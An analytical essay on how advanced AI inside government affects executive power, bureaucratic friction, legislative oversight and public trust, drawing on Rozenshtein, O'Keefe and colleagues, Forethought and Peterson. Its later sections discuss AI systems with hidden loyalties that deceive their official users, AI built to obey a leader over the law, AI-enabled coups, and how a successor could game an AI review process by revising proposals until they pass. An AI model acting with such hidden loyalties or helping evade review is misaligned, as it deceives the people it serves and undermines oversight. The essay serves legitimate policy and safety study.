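# Advanced AI inside the state: executive power, bureaucracy, legislatures, public trust and the organisation of AI policy

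## How governments control their officials, and what AI changes

Public administration is the work of carrying out the law, such as assessing taxes, issuing visas, paying benefits and inspecting restaurants. Elected politicians set the rules, but career officials whom no voter chose do nearly all of the work. These officials belong to the executive, the branch of the state made up of the head of government, ministers, departments and agencies. Political scientists have long studied how leaders control these officials and how the public controls the leaders. Interest in the subject has grown because governments now use artificial intelligence for part of the officials' work, and the newest systems can carry out whole tasks that used to need a person.

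### Delegation and its difficulties

Democratic government depends on delegation. Voters choose a legislature, the legislature passes laws and leaves the executive to apply them, and the leader of the executive assigns the work to officials. Economists call whoever delegates a task the principal and whoever performs it the agent. Delegation is difficult because the agent may know more than the principal and want something else. Cameron and Gordon (2021), in *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability*, describe accountability as a relationship in which the agent has to answer to the principal for some action, under a system of rewards and sanctions. Such a system works only if the principal can find out what the agent did.

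Voters struggle to monitor their representatives. Few have time to look up how their representative voted, and fewer can judge whether a particular law left them better off. When one voter does the research, others benefit too, so everyone has a reason to leave it to somebody else. More information does not always help. Cameron and Gordon point out that when voters can see what a politician does but not the results, the politician has a motive to choose a popular measure while knowing that it will fail.

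The legislature has a similar problem with the executive. A statute may require "adequate" housing or "reasonable" fees, but a department decides what those words mean in practice, and it also holds the files and employs the specialists. A head of government cannot read the files either. Tax inspectors and visa officers know their cases far better than the leader does, and they bring their own professional standards, career worries and opinions of the policy to their work.

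Constitutions arrange these links differently. In a parliamentary system, the executive needs the legislature's support to stay in office. *Delegation and Accountability in Parliamentary Democracies* (Strøm 2000) argues that this arrangement may handle adverse selection (choosing the wrong agent) better than moral hazard (an agent misbehaving unobserved after being chosen). In the United States, voters elect the president separately, so officials answer both to Congress, which writes their statutes and budgets, and to the president, who, on the unitary executive theory, must control everything the executive branch does. Findings about presidents and AI therefore do not automatically apply to a prime minister who can lose office in a parliamentary vote.

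### Discretion, friction and capacity

Discretion is an official's freedom to choose how, or whether, to apply a rule in a particular case. A visa officer, for example, may have to decide whether a student intends to go home after finishing a course. No statute can settle this for every applicant, so the officer judges from evidence such as a bank statement and an employer's letter, and a colleague might decide differently. The political scientist Michael Lipsky argued in 1980 that officials like these effectively make policy through such judgements. *AI Governance under Political Turnover* (Peterson, 2026) builds on his work and adds that uniform rules can move judgement into writing the rules, defining the data and handling exceptions.

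Because leaders depend on officials, officials can also obstruct them by delaying, questioning, refusing or leaking, which is known as bureaucratic friction. If a new government lawfully orders the tax office to stop pursuing small debts and the staff keep finding reasons to carry on, they are blocking a policy that people voted for. But the same habits can stop an abuse. In September 1972 John Dean, counsel to President Nixon, gave the head of the US tax agency, Johnnie Walters, a list of people whom the White House wanted investigated, including supporters of Nixon's election opponent, George McGovern. Walters told Dean that acting on the request would be "disastrous", according to Time's *More Evidence*, and took the matter to the Treasury Secretary, George Shultz, who told him to do nothing. Dean kept pressing, but Walters and Shultz held out. The following year, Tax Notes recounts, Walters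 gave the list to congressional investigators.

In this episode, the White House needed somebody else's cooperation, and that person could refuse and keep the paper. Such friction is not a dependable safeguard. The outcome in September 1972 depended on two particular men, and Time reported that the president's aides had more success on other occasions.

Peterson describes how an executive might turn a regulatory agency against its opponents without needing the cooperation of the agency's officers. Normally, the executive must persuade many officers to read the rules selectively and justify themselves consistently, and any of them may refuse or leak. If the agency has rebuilt its work around a language model, the new leadership can process large numbers of cases, generate plausible reasons for each and revise submissions until they pass review. Peterson uses this stylised example to motivate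 a formal model and does not claim that it has happened anywhere.

State capacity is a government's ability to carry out what it has decided to do. If a parliament promises every applicant a passport within three weeks and the passport office has staff for half the applications, the promise fails however loyal the staff are. Most governments are drawn to AI mainly because it could increase their capacity. The OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026), a survey of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development's mostly wealthy member countries and several candidate countries, describes Alice, a Brazilian system that scans public purchasing for signs of fraud, error and waste. In 2023 Alice analysed nearly 191,000 purchases and triggered 203 audits of contracts worth the equivalent of €4.15 billion, and the time to process an audit fell from 400 days to 8. Those figures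 measure speed and volume, not how much fraud the audits stopped. Evidence on results is scarce in general. Only 10 of the 36 member countries in the survey reported measuring the impact of any AI use in government.

A government that needs fewer people to carry out a decision can issue passports faster, but it also has fewer people who might object to an unlawful order.

### How a legislature watches the executive

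McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, distinguished two ways a legislature can oversee agencies. In one, which they called "police patrol" oversight, the legislature examines a sample of what agencies do, on its own initiative, to find and discourage violations. The US Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026) gives the example of annual budget hearings, where subcommittees question agency heads about performance and plans.

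In "fire alarm" oversight, the legislature sets up rules and procedures that let citizens and interest groups examine an agency's decisions, accuse it of departing from the law's goals and seek a remedy from the agency, the courts or the legislature. It then waits for somebody to complain. In the manual's example, from 2014, news outlets and an inspector general (an internal watchdog) reported long waits for care at veterans' health facilities and the deaths of veterans on the waiting lists. Congress then investigated and passed legislation.

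Fire alarms take a legislature much less work than patrols because other people do the watching. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that a Congress that seldom patrols has not necessarily given up its duty, and the prospect of an alarm may keep officials in line before anybody raises one. But the system depends on who complains. Cameron and Gordon summarise a model by the economist Canice Prendergast in which clients complain when an agency refuses them a benefit but keep quiet when it grants one by mistake, so the legislature hears about only one kind of error. They also describe research on American courts in which a judge with extreme views raises the alarm so often that the higher court stops listening.

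AI affects both methods. An alarm depends on somebody noticing a wrong, and a person who receives a refusal letter may have no idea that software produced it, or that thousands of others received the same one. Officials can raise alarms too, as Walters did, but an office with fewer officials has fewer people who might notice a wrong. AI could make patrols easier, because software can record each step it takes in a case, which few human officials do. Peterson notes that routine documentation and standard complaint procedures make it easier for outsiders to verify a violation. To benefit, a legislature needs the right to see the records and staff who can interpret them.

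### From automated decisions to advanced AI

Governments were automating decisions long before chatbots. An automated decision system is any software that makes or largely determines an official decision about a person. Many are simple, such as a program that calculates a student's grant from their age, household and family income. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) is the classic account of how automation changes officials' discretion. Bovens and Zouridis observed that in some large agencies, the officials who used to deal with individual clients had vanished, and system analysts and software designers had become the key actors. Choices that clerks had once made at the counter were now made when the program was written, and they applied to everybody.

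Advanced AI means general-purpose models and agents like those at the frontier in 2025 and 2026. It differs from the grant calculator in two ways that affect control. First, it can do a wider range of work. Peterson writes that a large language model can interpret and produce text across many sorts of case: it can summarise a file, draft a letter to the applicant, turn a policy into working instructions or write the code for a procedure. Second, it is less predictable. A rule-based program returns the same answer to the same inputs, and an auditor can in principle read the rule, whereas language models are probabilistic and can fail in ways that are hard to see. Peterson argues that an agency using one in work governed by law has to add thresholds, exception rules, written reasons and records. Discretion then lies partly with the people who design those controls and partly with the company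 that trained the model, none of whom meet the applicant.

An AI agent is a system that uses software tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction. By late 2026 an agent with access to a department's systems could open a case file, compare the documents with the rules, write to the applicant for a missing payslip and prepare a decision. The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* describes groups of agents that divide up an objective and pursue it over long periods, but adds that developers still see a need for better security, privacy and accuracy. These systems are also agents in the economist's sense, since an official who delegates a task to software cannot watch every step.

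### How far adoption goes

AI's effect on control depends heavily on how deeply governments adopt it. At the shallowest level, AI is a tool for one official. A caseworker asks a chatbot to draft a letter, corrects the draft and signs it. The caseworker still knows what the letter is about and can refuse to send it. Most government use of generative AI looks like this. In the OECD survey, 20 of 36 countries used it to help public servants with tasks such as drafting and searching, and 15 used it to produce reports or summaries for decision-makers.

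A redesigned process goes further, because the department rearranges the work around the software. Korea has a system that drafts requests for proposals, which invite companies to bid for government contracts, and checks them against procurement rules. The OECD reports that the system cut preparation time by 70 per cent. Officials still take part in such a process, but they see what the software passes to them, in the order and form its designers chose. Much of the discretion has moved to the designers, as Bovens and Zouridis described for older systems.

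At the deepest level, agents run a whole function. In a benefits office, for example, agents could receive claims, request evidence, decide cases and make payments, while a small human staff sets the instructions and hears appeals. Friction would then remain only where someone had built it in, for instance through a rule that a person must approve each refusal. The OECD found that governments favoured using AI to help officials over fully automating decisions. However, its data come mostly from 2023 and 2024, before the current generation of agents, and exclude Germany and the United States, which did not take part.

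### Four outcomes, and two meanings of AI policy

Adopting AI may affect executive power, bureaucratic capacity, legislative oversight and public trust, and these need not all rise or fall together. A leader might gain control over the departments while the departments get better at their work and the legislature becomes less able to monitor either. Public trust could rise with faster service, or fall once people learn how an agency reached its decisions.

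The technology does not determine how governments will use it. Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?*, discuss an American health programme that, they say, rewards vendors for using AI to quickly reject treatment requests deemed wasteful. They point out that the same software could instead be used to approve necessary treatment sooner. Similarly, they argue that AI could help legislators' offices draft bills and hear from constituents, or could simply encode the wishes of party leaders and powerful interest groups. These examples show that both kinds of use are possible, but not which is more likely.

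A government's use of AI in its own departments is also different from its AI policy, which covers the rules, subsidies and restrictions it applies to companies and the public. In practice the two overlap, partly because the same institutions handle both. Spain's AI supervision agency, AESIA, oversees both private firms and public bodies, and drafts guidelines for AI in public services. Use and policy also overlap in purchasing. The OECD notes that governments rely on commercial products such as Microsoft Copilot and ChatGPT, which makes the state a customer of companies it may also have to regulate. The state can use its contracts to demand safeguards that no statute requires, but it can also become so dependent on a supplier that strict regulation would be awkward.

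### Kinds of evidence

Research on these questions comes from several disciplines, and their results are not interchangeable. For example, Peterson's threshold for when a successor can exploit an AI system is deduced from assumptions, while the OECD's percentages come from governments' own answers to a questionnaire.

| Kind of evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
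| Legal argument | Which powers and limits follow from a constitution or statute | Whether leaders will use the powers or respect the limits |
| Formal model | What follows from stated assumptions about motives and information | Whether the assumptions fit a real government |
| AI inventory (a published list of the systems departments use) or audit | What departments report, and whether required safeguards exist | Unreported systems, and often the effects on people |
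| Case report | How a failure or refusal came about in one place | How common such events are |
| Trial | Whether a tool changed officials' speed, accuracy or judgement in the test | Effects over years, or across a whole department |
| Survey or survey experiment | What people say they trust, and whether a change in the description alters their answers | How they behave when a real decision affects them |
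| Comparison of institutions | How countries divide responsibility and what formal powers each body has | Whether the arrangement caused the results |

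## Legal arguments that AI strengthens the head of government

The law often gives a head of government more power than one person can use. In *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, Alan Rozenshtein (2025), a law professor and former Justice Department lawyer, argues that practical limits have restrained American presidents more than legal ones, and that AI will remove those practical limits. Presidents have lacked the staff, time and information to use all the authority that courts would allow them. If AI supplies these, a president becomes more powerful without any change in the law.

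Rozenshtein describes five ways AI could strengthen a president. Four widen what a president can do, through emergency powers, law enforcement, government messaging and national security. The fifth gives the president closer control over how officials use the powers they already have. He thinks existing tools, or those of the next few years, are enough for all five, so his argument does not depend on AI that surpasses humans.

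### Emergency powers

American presidents draw emergency powers from the Constitution and statutes. During the Civil War, Abraham Lincoln blockaded Southern ports and spent money Congress had not authorised, claiming authority as commander in chief. In March 1933 Franklin Roosevelt closed every bank in the country under an existing act of Congress. Courts usually defer to the president in such cases. Rozenshtein cites Supreme Court rulings that upheld Lincoln's blockade, the internment of Japanese Americans and the first Trump administration's travel bans.

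In his view, these powers stayed within bounds because emergencies ended. AI could change that by letting foreign adversaries find and attack weaknesses in power grids, banks and water systems at a previously impossible scale. He imagines a president responding to one such attack by monitoring all network traffic and screening financial transactions. The crisis passes within 48 hours, but the monitoring stays in place and can be used in the next emergency.

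The weakest claim in Rozenshtein's argument is that emergencies used to be temporary. By his count, the United States already had more than 40 national emergencies in force, so the old limit had largely gone before AI arrived. He also acknowledges that courts do not always defer to the president. In the *Youngstown* case of 1952, for example, the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing the country's steel mills during the Korean War.

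### Enforcing every rule

Governments have more rules than they can enforce, so prosecutors choose their cases and police overlook small offences. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the US Supreme Court held that judges should not normally review an agency's decision to leave a violation alone, since agencies must ration scarce resources. Rozenshtein worries that AI could end this scarcity. A president could order a single system to identify everyone who has overstayed a visa and generate an enforcement action against each person, leaving immigration officers to carry out the system's instructions.

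The Constitution requires the president to "take Care that the Laws be faithfully executed". A president who fully enforced every law could claim to be doing that, and might even argue that the clause requires it once technology makes it possible. Rozenshtein thinks other constitutional objections could fail too. Software that treats identical violations the same way might satisfy the guarantee of equal protection, and if it made fewer mistakes than officials, it might also satisfy due process.

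Full enforcement would make the law harsher than the legislature intended, because legislators set penalties on the assumption that most offenders would escape them. If a hypothetical offence carries a fine of $5,000 and the authorities detect it 2% of the time, each offence costs the offender $100 on average. With full detection it would cost $5,000, fifty times as much, without any change in the law. Total fines would rise by less than that, because certain punishment would deter some people, but everyone who still offended would pay the full $5,000. To restore the old average, the legislature would have to cut the fine to $100.

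This argument is weakest where it moves from detecting violations to punishing them. The government still has to give people notice, hear their objections and handle their appeals, and in immigration cases somebody has to make the arrests. A president may not want full enforcement anyway, since it would fall on supporters as well as opponents. If 10,000 people commit the offence in the illustration, the government could detect all of them but fine only 200. The average cost would still be $100, but officials could now pick the 200 from a complete list instead of fining whoever they happened to catch. *Heckler* would make it hard to challenge the decision to spare the other 9,800, unless judges concluded that a rule based on scarcity no longer applied. Such selective enforcement may be a greater danger than the total enforcement Rozenshtein describes, and it needs no new reading of the Constitution.

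### Government messaging at scale

The First Amendment protects free speech against the government but does not limit what the government itself says. Under this "government speech" doctrine, officials can promote their policies as often as they like. Staff, time and money used to limit how many messages they could send, but AI can write a different message for every citizen at almost no cost. Rozenshtein imagines a scandal in 2027 in which a White House system sends one voter invented crime statistics and tells her neighbour, a law student, that the investigation is a partisan attack on due process.

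The weakest part of his argument is the assumption that this volume of messages would persuade people. He cites leaked documents about GoLaxy, a Chinese company whose system monitors millions of posts a day and generates personalised replies, but he offers no measure of how many people changed their minds. The president's opponents can also produce text with little effort. Part of the scenario also falls outside the doctrine. The government in his scenario persuades social media companies to rank congressional hearings lower in people's feeds, and pressuring a company to demote other people's speech raises a separate First Amendment question.

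### The double black box

Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, uses the term "double black box" for opaque AI used under official secrecy. Rozenshtein describes the inner box as the AI system, whose reasoning even its designers cannot fully explain, and the outer box as the secrecy around national security. Congress can declare war, control spending and demand briefings, but it depends on the executive for the information it needs to use those powers well. Courts tend to defer to the executive on military matters. They treat many national security disputes as political questions outside their role, and the state secrets privilege can keep evidence from them.

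Speed adds to the problem because AI can remove the time that overseers used to have to react. In Rozenshtein's example, a foreign military's AI probes the control systems of the electricity grid on the US east coast at 3:47 a.m. An American system detects the probe and counterattacks under authority granted in advance. By 3:50 it has taken foreign air defences offline. An officer learns of this at 3:51, the president learns of it over breakfast, and the leaders of Congress learn of it from CNN later that day.

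The example fits poorly with the claim that AI strengthens the president, because the president had no part in a serious military operation. The executive gained power relative to Congress, but within the executive, power moved to whoever wrote the rules for counterattacks. Secrecy is a bigger obstacle to congressional oversight here than speed, since those people worked at ordinary human speed and Congress could examine the rules beforehand if the executive let it see them.

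### Applying the president's preferences to every decision

The unitary executive theory rests on a clause of the US Constitution that places "the executive Power" in "a President". Rozenshtein thinks the long legal debate over the theory has always mattered less than the practical problem that nobody can supervise 400 agencies and nearly three million employees. He quotes Harry Truman's prediction that Dwight Eisenhower, a former general, would sit in the Oval Office and say "Do this! Do that!", and nothing would happen.

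The White House could train a model on the president's speeches, orders and social media posts. Agencies would use it to check whether their memos and recommendations matched the president's priorities. Staff would regularly show the president a sample of the model's judgements and correct it where the president disagreed. The model could then supply a presidential "opinion" on matters the president had never considered, such as a wetlands permit or an organic food label. The same technology could monitor staff. Rozenshtein gives the real example of the Department of Government Efficiency, which reportedly used a language model on employees' emails about their work.

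Rozenshtein developed the idea in December 2025 in *Executive Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a conversation with another law professor, Jack Goldsmith. He says that most of what the executive does is decide individual cases, such as claims for social security or the fee on an import. These may be the easiest decisions to centralise. He thinks the government could already build a model to score every asylum application, and that the leadership could make the model as strict or as generous as it liked.

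Goldsmith doubted that a model could learn what a president wants, citing a second American strike on a boat in the campaign near Venezuela that President Trump later said he would not have wanted. Rozenshtein conceded that Trump's preferences are unstable and that AI would help least with prominent decisions, where close aides already try to work out what the president wants. But he argued that a model only has to be a better agent than the officials it replaces, and that most of the gain would come from minor decisions that no political appointee monitors. When Goldsmith questioned whether the government was competent enough to build such a system within three to five years, Rozenshtein accepted that it could take a long time and made a more modest claim, that even a 10 per cent increase in a president's power would matter a great deal.

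That claim is easier to defend, but the minor decisions are also where it is weakest. A president may have no view on organic labels for a model to learn. If so, the model's answer would be a guess, and the people who trained it would be making policy in the president's name.

### The Supreme Court and the power to dismiss officials

When Rozenshtein gave his lecture, the Supreme Court had yet to decide whether Congress could protect the heads of independent agencies from dismissal. Dismissal is the main subject of legal disputes over the unitary executive theory because people who can lose their jobs at any moment have a strong reason to obey. In *Myers* (1926), a case about a postmaster, the Court held that presidents can remove executive officers. In *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), however, it allowed Congress to protect members of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition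 and consumer law, because it regarded their work as mostly judicial and legislative. Congress gave dozens of other agencies similar protection.

In March 2025 President Trump dismissed two Democratic members of the commission, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. The statute allowed dismissal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. He accused them of none of these, telling them instead that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court struck down the protection by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) and overruled whatever remained of *Humphrey's Executor*. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the president must be able to remove officers who exercise the president's power, so that they answer to the president and the president answers to the people.

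Three justices dissented. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) summarises their objection that the Constitution has no clause on removal and that the Constitutional Convention did not debate the subject. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote that the majority had turned the duty to execute the laws into "a license to act in defiance of those very laws", according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026).

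On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court upheld, by five votes to four, the protection against at-will removal for governors of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, citing the history of the early national banks. The president had tried to dismiss one governor, Lisa Cook, over alleged mortgage fraud. The Court held that she was entitled to notice and a hearing first and could stay in office during the litigation, but it did not decide whether he may eventually dismiss her. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) describes the Federal Reserve as the only exception so far to the general rule that presidents can remove senior executive officers at will.

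These rulings support one part of Rozenshtein's argument. A president can now probably dismiss most agency heads who refuse to install a system that checks decisions against the president's preferences. But the agencies must still follow statutes. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Court has never questioned Congress's right to set general procedures for how agencies make rules and decide cases.

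It is less clear whether presidents can dismiss ordinary civil servants at will. Roberts referred broadly to "subordinates", and the ABA Journal reports that Gillian Metzger, an administrative law expert at Columbia University, found it notable that he cited no exception for civil service protections. Other precedents, however, support those protections. The next test may be the case of Megan Jackler and Brandon Jaroch, two immigration judges whom the government dismissed in February 2025. CBS News' *Trump's firings of federal officials set stage for next test* reports that a federal appeals court planned to hear the case in autumn 2026. The judges' lawyer told CBS News that the government's argument could let a president dismiss every civil servant at will.

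### Four checks that depend on people

Civil service protections matter to the debate about AI because they make it safer for officials to say no. *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* (O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter, 2026) considers what would happen if AI agents did the work of many civil servants. They start from the hypothesis that AI will strengthen the executive more than Congress or the courts unless policy prevents it. They argue that data centres and models are easier to control centrally than millions of skilled people, and that a single president can exploit this faster than a divided legislature can. They name four checks that could weaken.

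AI could weaken one check on the head of government, which is officials' refusal of unlawful orders. An official may object on moral grounds or fear prosecution under a later president, and the law protects those who refuse to break it. Johnnie Walters, the head of the US tax agency, refused to act on the Nixon White House's list of political enemies. An AI system has no career or liberty to lose, and O'Keefe and colleagues expect governments to optimise it for obedience unless the law requires otherwise, though developers could choose a different design. Rozenshtein mentions "law-following AI", which would refuse illegal orders, but says that researchers still have to work out how to teach a model what following the law means.

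Leaks are another check. The public learned of the My Lai massacre, the Pentagon Papers and the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib because people inside the government disclosed them. AI systems will be designed to keep secrets, so officials might come to prefer them for their most controversial work. The public would see the systems' logs only if somebody with access released them.

Courts also need time to stop an illegal policy. Suppose an agency takes three months to cancel 50,000 work permits by hand. A judge who finds the policy illegal could stop it after the first few thousand. AI agents might cancel all the permits overnight, before a judge could rule. The people affected would then have to sue after the fact, which is harder, especially against the federal government. How much this matters depends on whether the action can be undone. A military strike can't be reversed, while a cancelled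 permit can be restored, though its holder might not get their job back.

The remaining check is people's ability to tell who acted. They can usually establish whether a person at their door is a federal officer, but an AI agent could hack a rival politician's computer without revealing that it worked for the government. This is the least specific to AI of the four concerns, because governments could hide their role in hacking long before AI.

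### Replies to the argument

The most direct reply is that elected leaders ought to control officials. Goldsmith put this to Rozenshtein, noting that voters choose the president and not the bureaucracy, and that presidents as far back as Thomas Jefferson have wanted more control over it. In response, Rozenshtein asked people to imagine the same power in the hands of the politician they most dislike. He also argued that a balance between the president, Congress and career officials may express the will of the people better than the president alone. But he admitted that at this point the dispute is about democratic theory rather than AI.

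The reply is strong where the president gives a lawful order on a subject that voters knew about. It is weaker where a model generates the president's position on something the president never considered, since nobody voted for that position. It does not justify unlawful orders. Goldsmith asked Rozenshtein to assume that the law would constrain the AI, and saw no reason to speak of dictatorship if it did. Rozenshtein responded that this argument depended heavily on the assumption, because nobody yet knows how to build such a constraint or whether Congress would require one.

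O'Keefe and colleagues accept that friction also obstructs lawful policy. They write that a more powerful executive is not a problem in itself and that reasonable people disagree about how far friction should check it. In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, Nicholas Caputo (2026) describes how the US government recently took three years to change one number in its air quality standard for fine particles. Officials had to process 700,000 comments and wrote a 200-page preamble to a rule that, by statute, needs only a "concise" statement of its basis and purpose. If AI could shorten that work, few people would miss the delay, though automating it might also remove some of the people who would refuse an illegal order.

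Caputo goes further and challenges the idea that a more capable government must be harder to control. He agrees that capability and control have conflicted in the past. Since 1887, when Congress created the first modern regulatory agency to deal with the railways, governments have hired experts to handle complex technology, and courts and legislators have struggled to understand what the experts were doing. Judges responded by focusing more on whether an agency had followed the right procedure and less on whether its decision was correct. The procedures multiplied until they too became hard to understand. Caputo reads *Slaughter* as part of an attempt by the Supreme Court to make government easier to follow by placing responsibility on the president, even though this means losing expertise.

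Caputo thinks AI could avoid this trade-off. Punch cards and computers produced more records, but human experts still had to read them. A language model can search a huge file, put technical material into plain language and identify the assumptions behind a conclusion. An agency could use it to process public comments, and a court or congressional committee could use it to test the agency's reasoning. He also proposes new legal duties, including a "Model and System Dossier" that would document each AI system an agency uses.

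Caputo's argument depends on overseers being able to see the records. They often can in ordinary rule-making, because the law already requires agencies to publish reasons and keep a file. But national security records often stay classified, and a better tool for reading files doesn't help overseers who can't get them. Caputo and Rozenshtein could therefore both be right about different parts of the state. Caputo also recognises that understanding a decision is only a precondition for holding somebody responsible. A committee might learn exactly how an agency had misused its power and still lack the votes to stop it.

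### Parliamentary systems

Rozenshtein suggested to Goldsmith that someone could write a version of his argument about any government, because every ruler has to work through subordinates. This is plausible for the practical half of the argument. Like presidents, prime ministers have too few staff to enforce every rule or read every file, and their security services can hide an opaque system behind official secrecy. The arguments about near-total enforcement and the double black box therefore apply fairly well to prime ministers too.

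The legal part of these arguments depends on the US Constitution. Emergency powers would grow in the same way elsewhere only if a country's laws gave the executive similar freedom and its courts were similarly deferential. Any government can use AI to produce messages cheaply, but the government speech doctrine is American, and other countries may set their own limits on official publicity.

The model that applies a leader's preferences to every decision is the hardest to transfer to parliamentary systems. In many of them, ministers hold legal powers in their own right and answer to parliament for their departments, and in a coalition they come from different parties. A model trained on the prime minister's speeches would have no obvious authority over a minister from another party, who might want a separate model. But a prime minister with a disciplined majority can pass a law authorising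 such a system, whereas an American president might have to rely on existing powers.

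## Models of loyalty and control when software replaces officials

Rozenshtein assumes that the head of government gains power when AI does officials' work, but other researchers disagree about who gains. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that a leader with loyal AI systems would no longer need other people's cooperation. Peterson worries more about the next leader, who inherits procedures that a well-meaning government designed. In *The Chancellor Trap* (2026), Niu expects leaders to lose power to whoever controls the systems that summarise and draft for them.

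### Ruling without other people's cooperation

Like O'Keefe and colleagues, Forethought, a research institute that studies AI strategy, worries about losing officials who might refuse an unlawful order. Its April 2025 report extends the argument to soldiers and other workers. Even a dictator needs these people today, but a leader could replace them with obedient AI. The report is about AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as weapons research, political strategy and public administration, which is far beyond the systems that existed when it was published.

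In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an August 2025 interview on the podcast AXRP, Davidson distinguishes military coups, in which officers seize power abruptly, from executive coups, in which a head of state removes the checks on their own power one by one. He gives Venezuela as an example of an executive coup. Military coups are very rare in mature democracies, but he thinks executive coups are a more realistic danger there, and that AI makes them more plausible.

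The simplest of Forethought's three risk factors is an AI workforce that openly obeys one person. For example, a president might insist that military robots obey the commander-in-chief, and their developer might train them to follow both the law and the president without settling which comes first. If the two conflicted, the robots might carry out an illegal order. Forethought expects public pressure for AI that follows the law, but thinks a determined leader could overcome that pressure, especially in a war or other emergency. Davidson told AXRP that a president could make a legal case for robots that simply obey, though he thinks such robots would go against the intention of the US Constitution.

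An AI system could also have a hidden loyalty, meaning it serves someone other than its official user without that user knowing. A government might test such a system, find nothing wrong and install it in many departments. Forethought considers the most likely beneficiary to be an executive at the company that built the system, so in this case the head of government could be the victim. Researchers have built demonstration models that conceal their aims, but Forethought judged in 2025 that such deception was still basic and easy to discover. Both deception and detection will improve, and nobody knows which will improve faster. A head of government may not need hidden loyalty, since they have enough authority to demand loyalty openly.

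The last risk factor is exclusive access, where a few executives or officials have much more capable AI than everyone else. They could use it to plan political strategy or find loopholes in the law while courts, legislators and opponents had weaker systems. Forethought expects rising costs to reduce the number of leading developers, and secrecy to reduce the number of people who can use their best models. In the AXRP interview, Davidson was less sure that exclusive access would be enough for an executive coup. He thought a leader would mainly use it to work out how to get loyal systems installed across the state.

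The argument is weakest on the transition. A leader needs people to buy, test and install the systems that will replace people, and those people can refuse while they still have their jobs. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a popular president installs loyal AI throughout the executive despite resignations and an outcry in the press, and the courts allow it. This could happen, but it depends on judges and enough officials giving way. The leader could also be wrong about whom the AI serves. Davidson accepts that a president might stage a coup with systems that only seem obedient and later lose power to them.

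### How much protection reluctant officials give

The more officials an unlawful order needs, the more likely it is that one of them will stop it. Suppose each official has a 1% chance of refusing or leaking, independently of the others, and that one refusal or leak is enough to stop the order. The chance that all *n* officials cooperate is then 0.99 to the power *n*, which is 90% for 10 officials, 37% for 100 and 0.7% for 500. A department that automated 490 of its 500 posts would therefore raise the leader's chance of success from under 1% to 90%, even if the ten remaining officials were just as likely to refuse or leak as before.

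Real officials do not decide independently, because they watch one another. Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, as Davidson described it on AXRP, argues that soldiers in a coup mostly want to be on the winning side. The plotters therefore try to make success look certain. They might capture a radio station and announce victory, or gather the generals and tell them everyone has already agreed. If nobody in the room objects, each general takes the others' silence as support. A minority can win this way even if most of the army opposes the coup.

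Shared expectations can make a large staff much less protective than it would be if officials decided independently. Suppose that nine times out of ten, all 500 officials expect their colleagues to comply, and nobody refuses. The tenth time, the mood is rebellious, and each official has a 10% chance of refusing. Each official's overall chance of refusing is 1%, but the chance that nobody refuses is about 90%, compared with less than 1% if they decided independently. Shared expectations can also protect democratic institutions. Forethought attributes the rarity of military coups in mature democracies partly to soldiers' expectation that their colleagues will stay loyal to those institutions.

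Copies of one AI model are likely to be even less independent, because they have the same training. If 500 copies always gave the same answer, and the model refused a certain kind of order 1% of the time, the chance that none refused would be 99%, and adding more copies would not change it. In practice, copies see different files and their answers vary somewhat at random, so a few might refuse when the others comply. But occasional refusals may achieve little if the leader can reword the order and try again.

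Uniform behaviour could also protect the public. If a developer trained a model to refuse unlawful orders reliably, every copy would refuse them, which no large group of people has ever done. But every copy would also share any hidden loyalty in the original model. Government by copies of one model therefore depends heavily on how the developer trained it and who can change it. Davidson adds that a plotter would not need the loyalty of every system, and that a tenth might be enough if the rest did nothing in a constitutional crisis.

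### Procedures that the next leader inherits

In Peterson's model, a government adopts AI in good faith and the software works as its designers intended. The danger comes from a later leader who learns how to get abusive decisions through it. The theory does not depend on AI being disloyal or surpassing human experts.

The model has three stages. At the start, the state has safeguards that change slowly, such as independent reviewers and an appeals system. The government then comes under pressure to cut costs and delays, and chooses how many decisions to put through AI-assisted review and how far to standardise that review. Finally, a new executive inherits the system. The new executive is autocratic with probability δ and democratic with probability 1 − δ.

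The law does not clearly allow or forbid some proposals, but the review process still has to pass or flag them. Peterson calls the resulting boundary between passed and flagged proposals the "alignment surface". An autocratic successor can find this boundary by revising a flagged proposal until it passes. For example, if a government wants to take licences away from hostile broadcasters, the review might flag a rule that names them but pass a new reporting requirement that catches the same companies.

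This works better when the review is consistent, because the successor can then apply lessons from each attempt to the next. Peterson calls this consistency "codification" and argues that large-scale use makes it hard to avoid. Suppose a department has 100,000 cases a month and enough staff to examine 5,000 by hand. Staff can check half the cases if the AI system handles 10,000, but only one in 20 if it handles all 100,000, and fixed rules must then settle the other 95,000.

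In the main version of the model, an autocratic successor's chance of success by this route stays within a chosen limit *p* only if:

μ₀ + η*xs* ≤ −ln(1 − *p*)

Here *x* is the share of official decisions that go through AI-assisted review, and *s* is the degree of codification, from 0 to 1. The term μ₀ measures the opportunities for abuse that would exist without a standardised system, and η measures how much a large, codified system adds to them. Stronger safeguards reduce both μ₀ and η.

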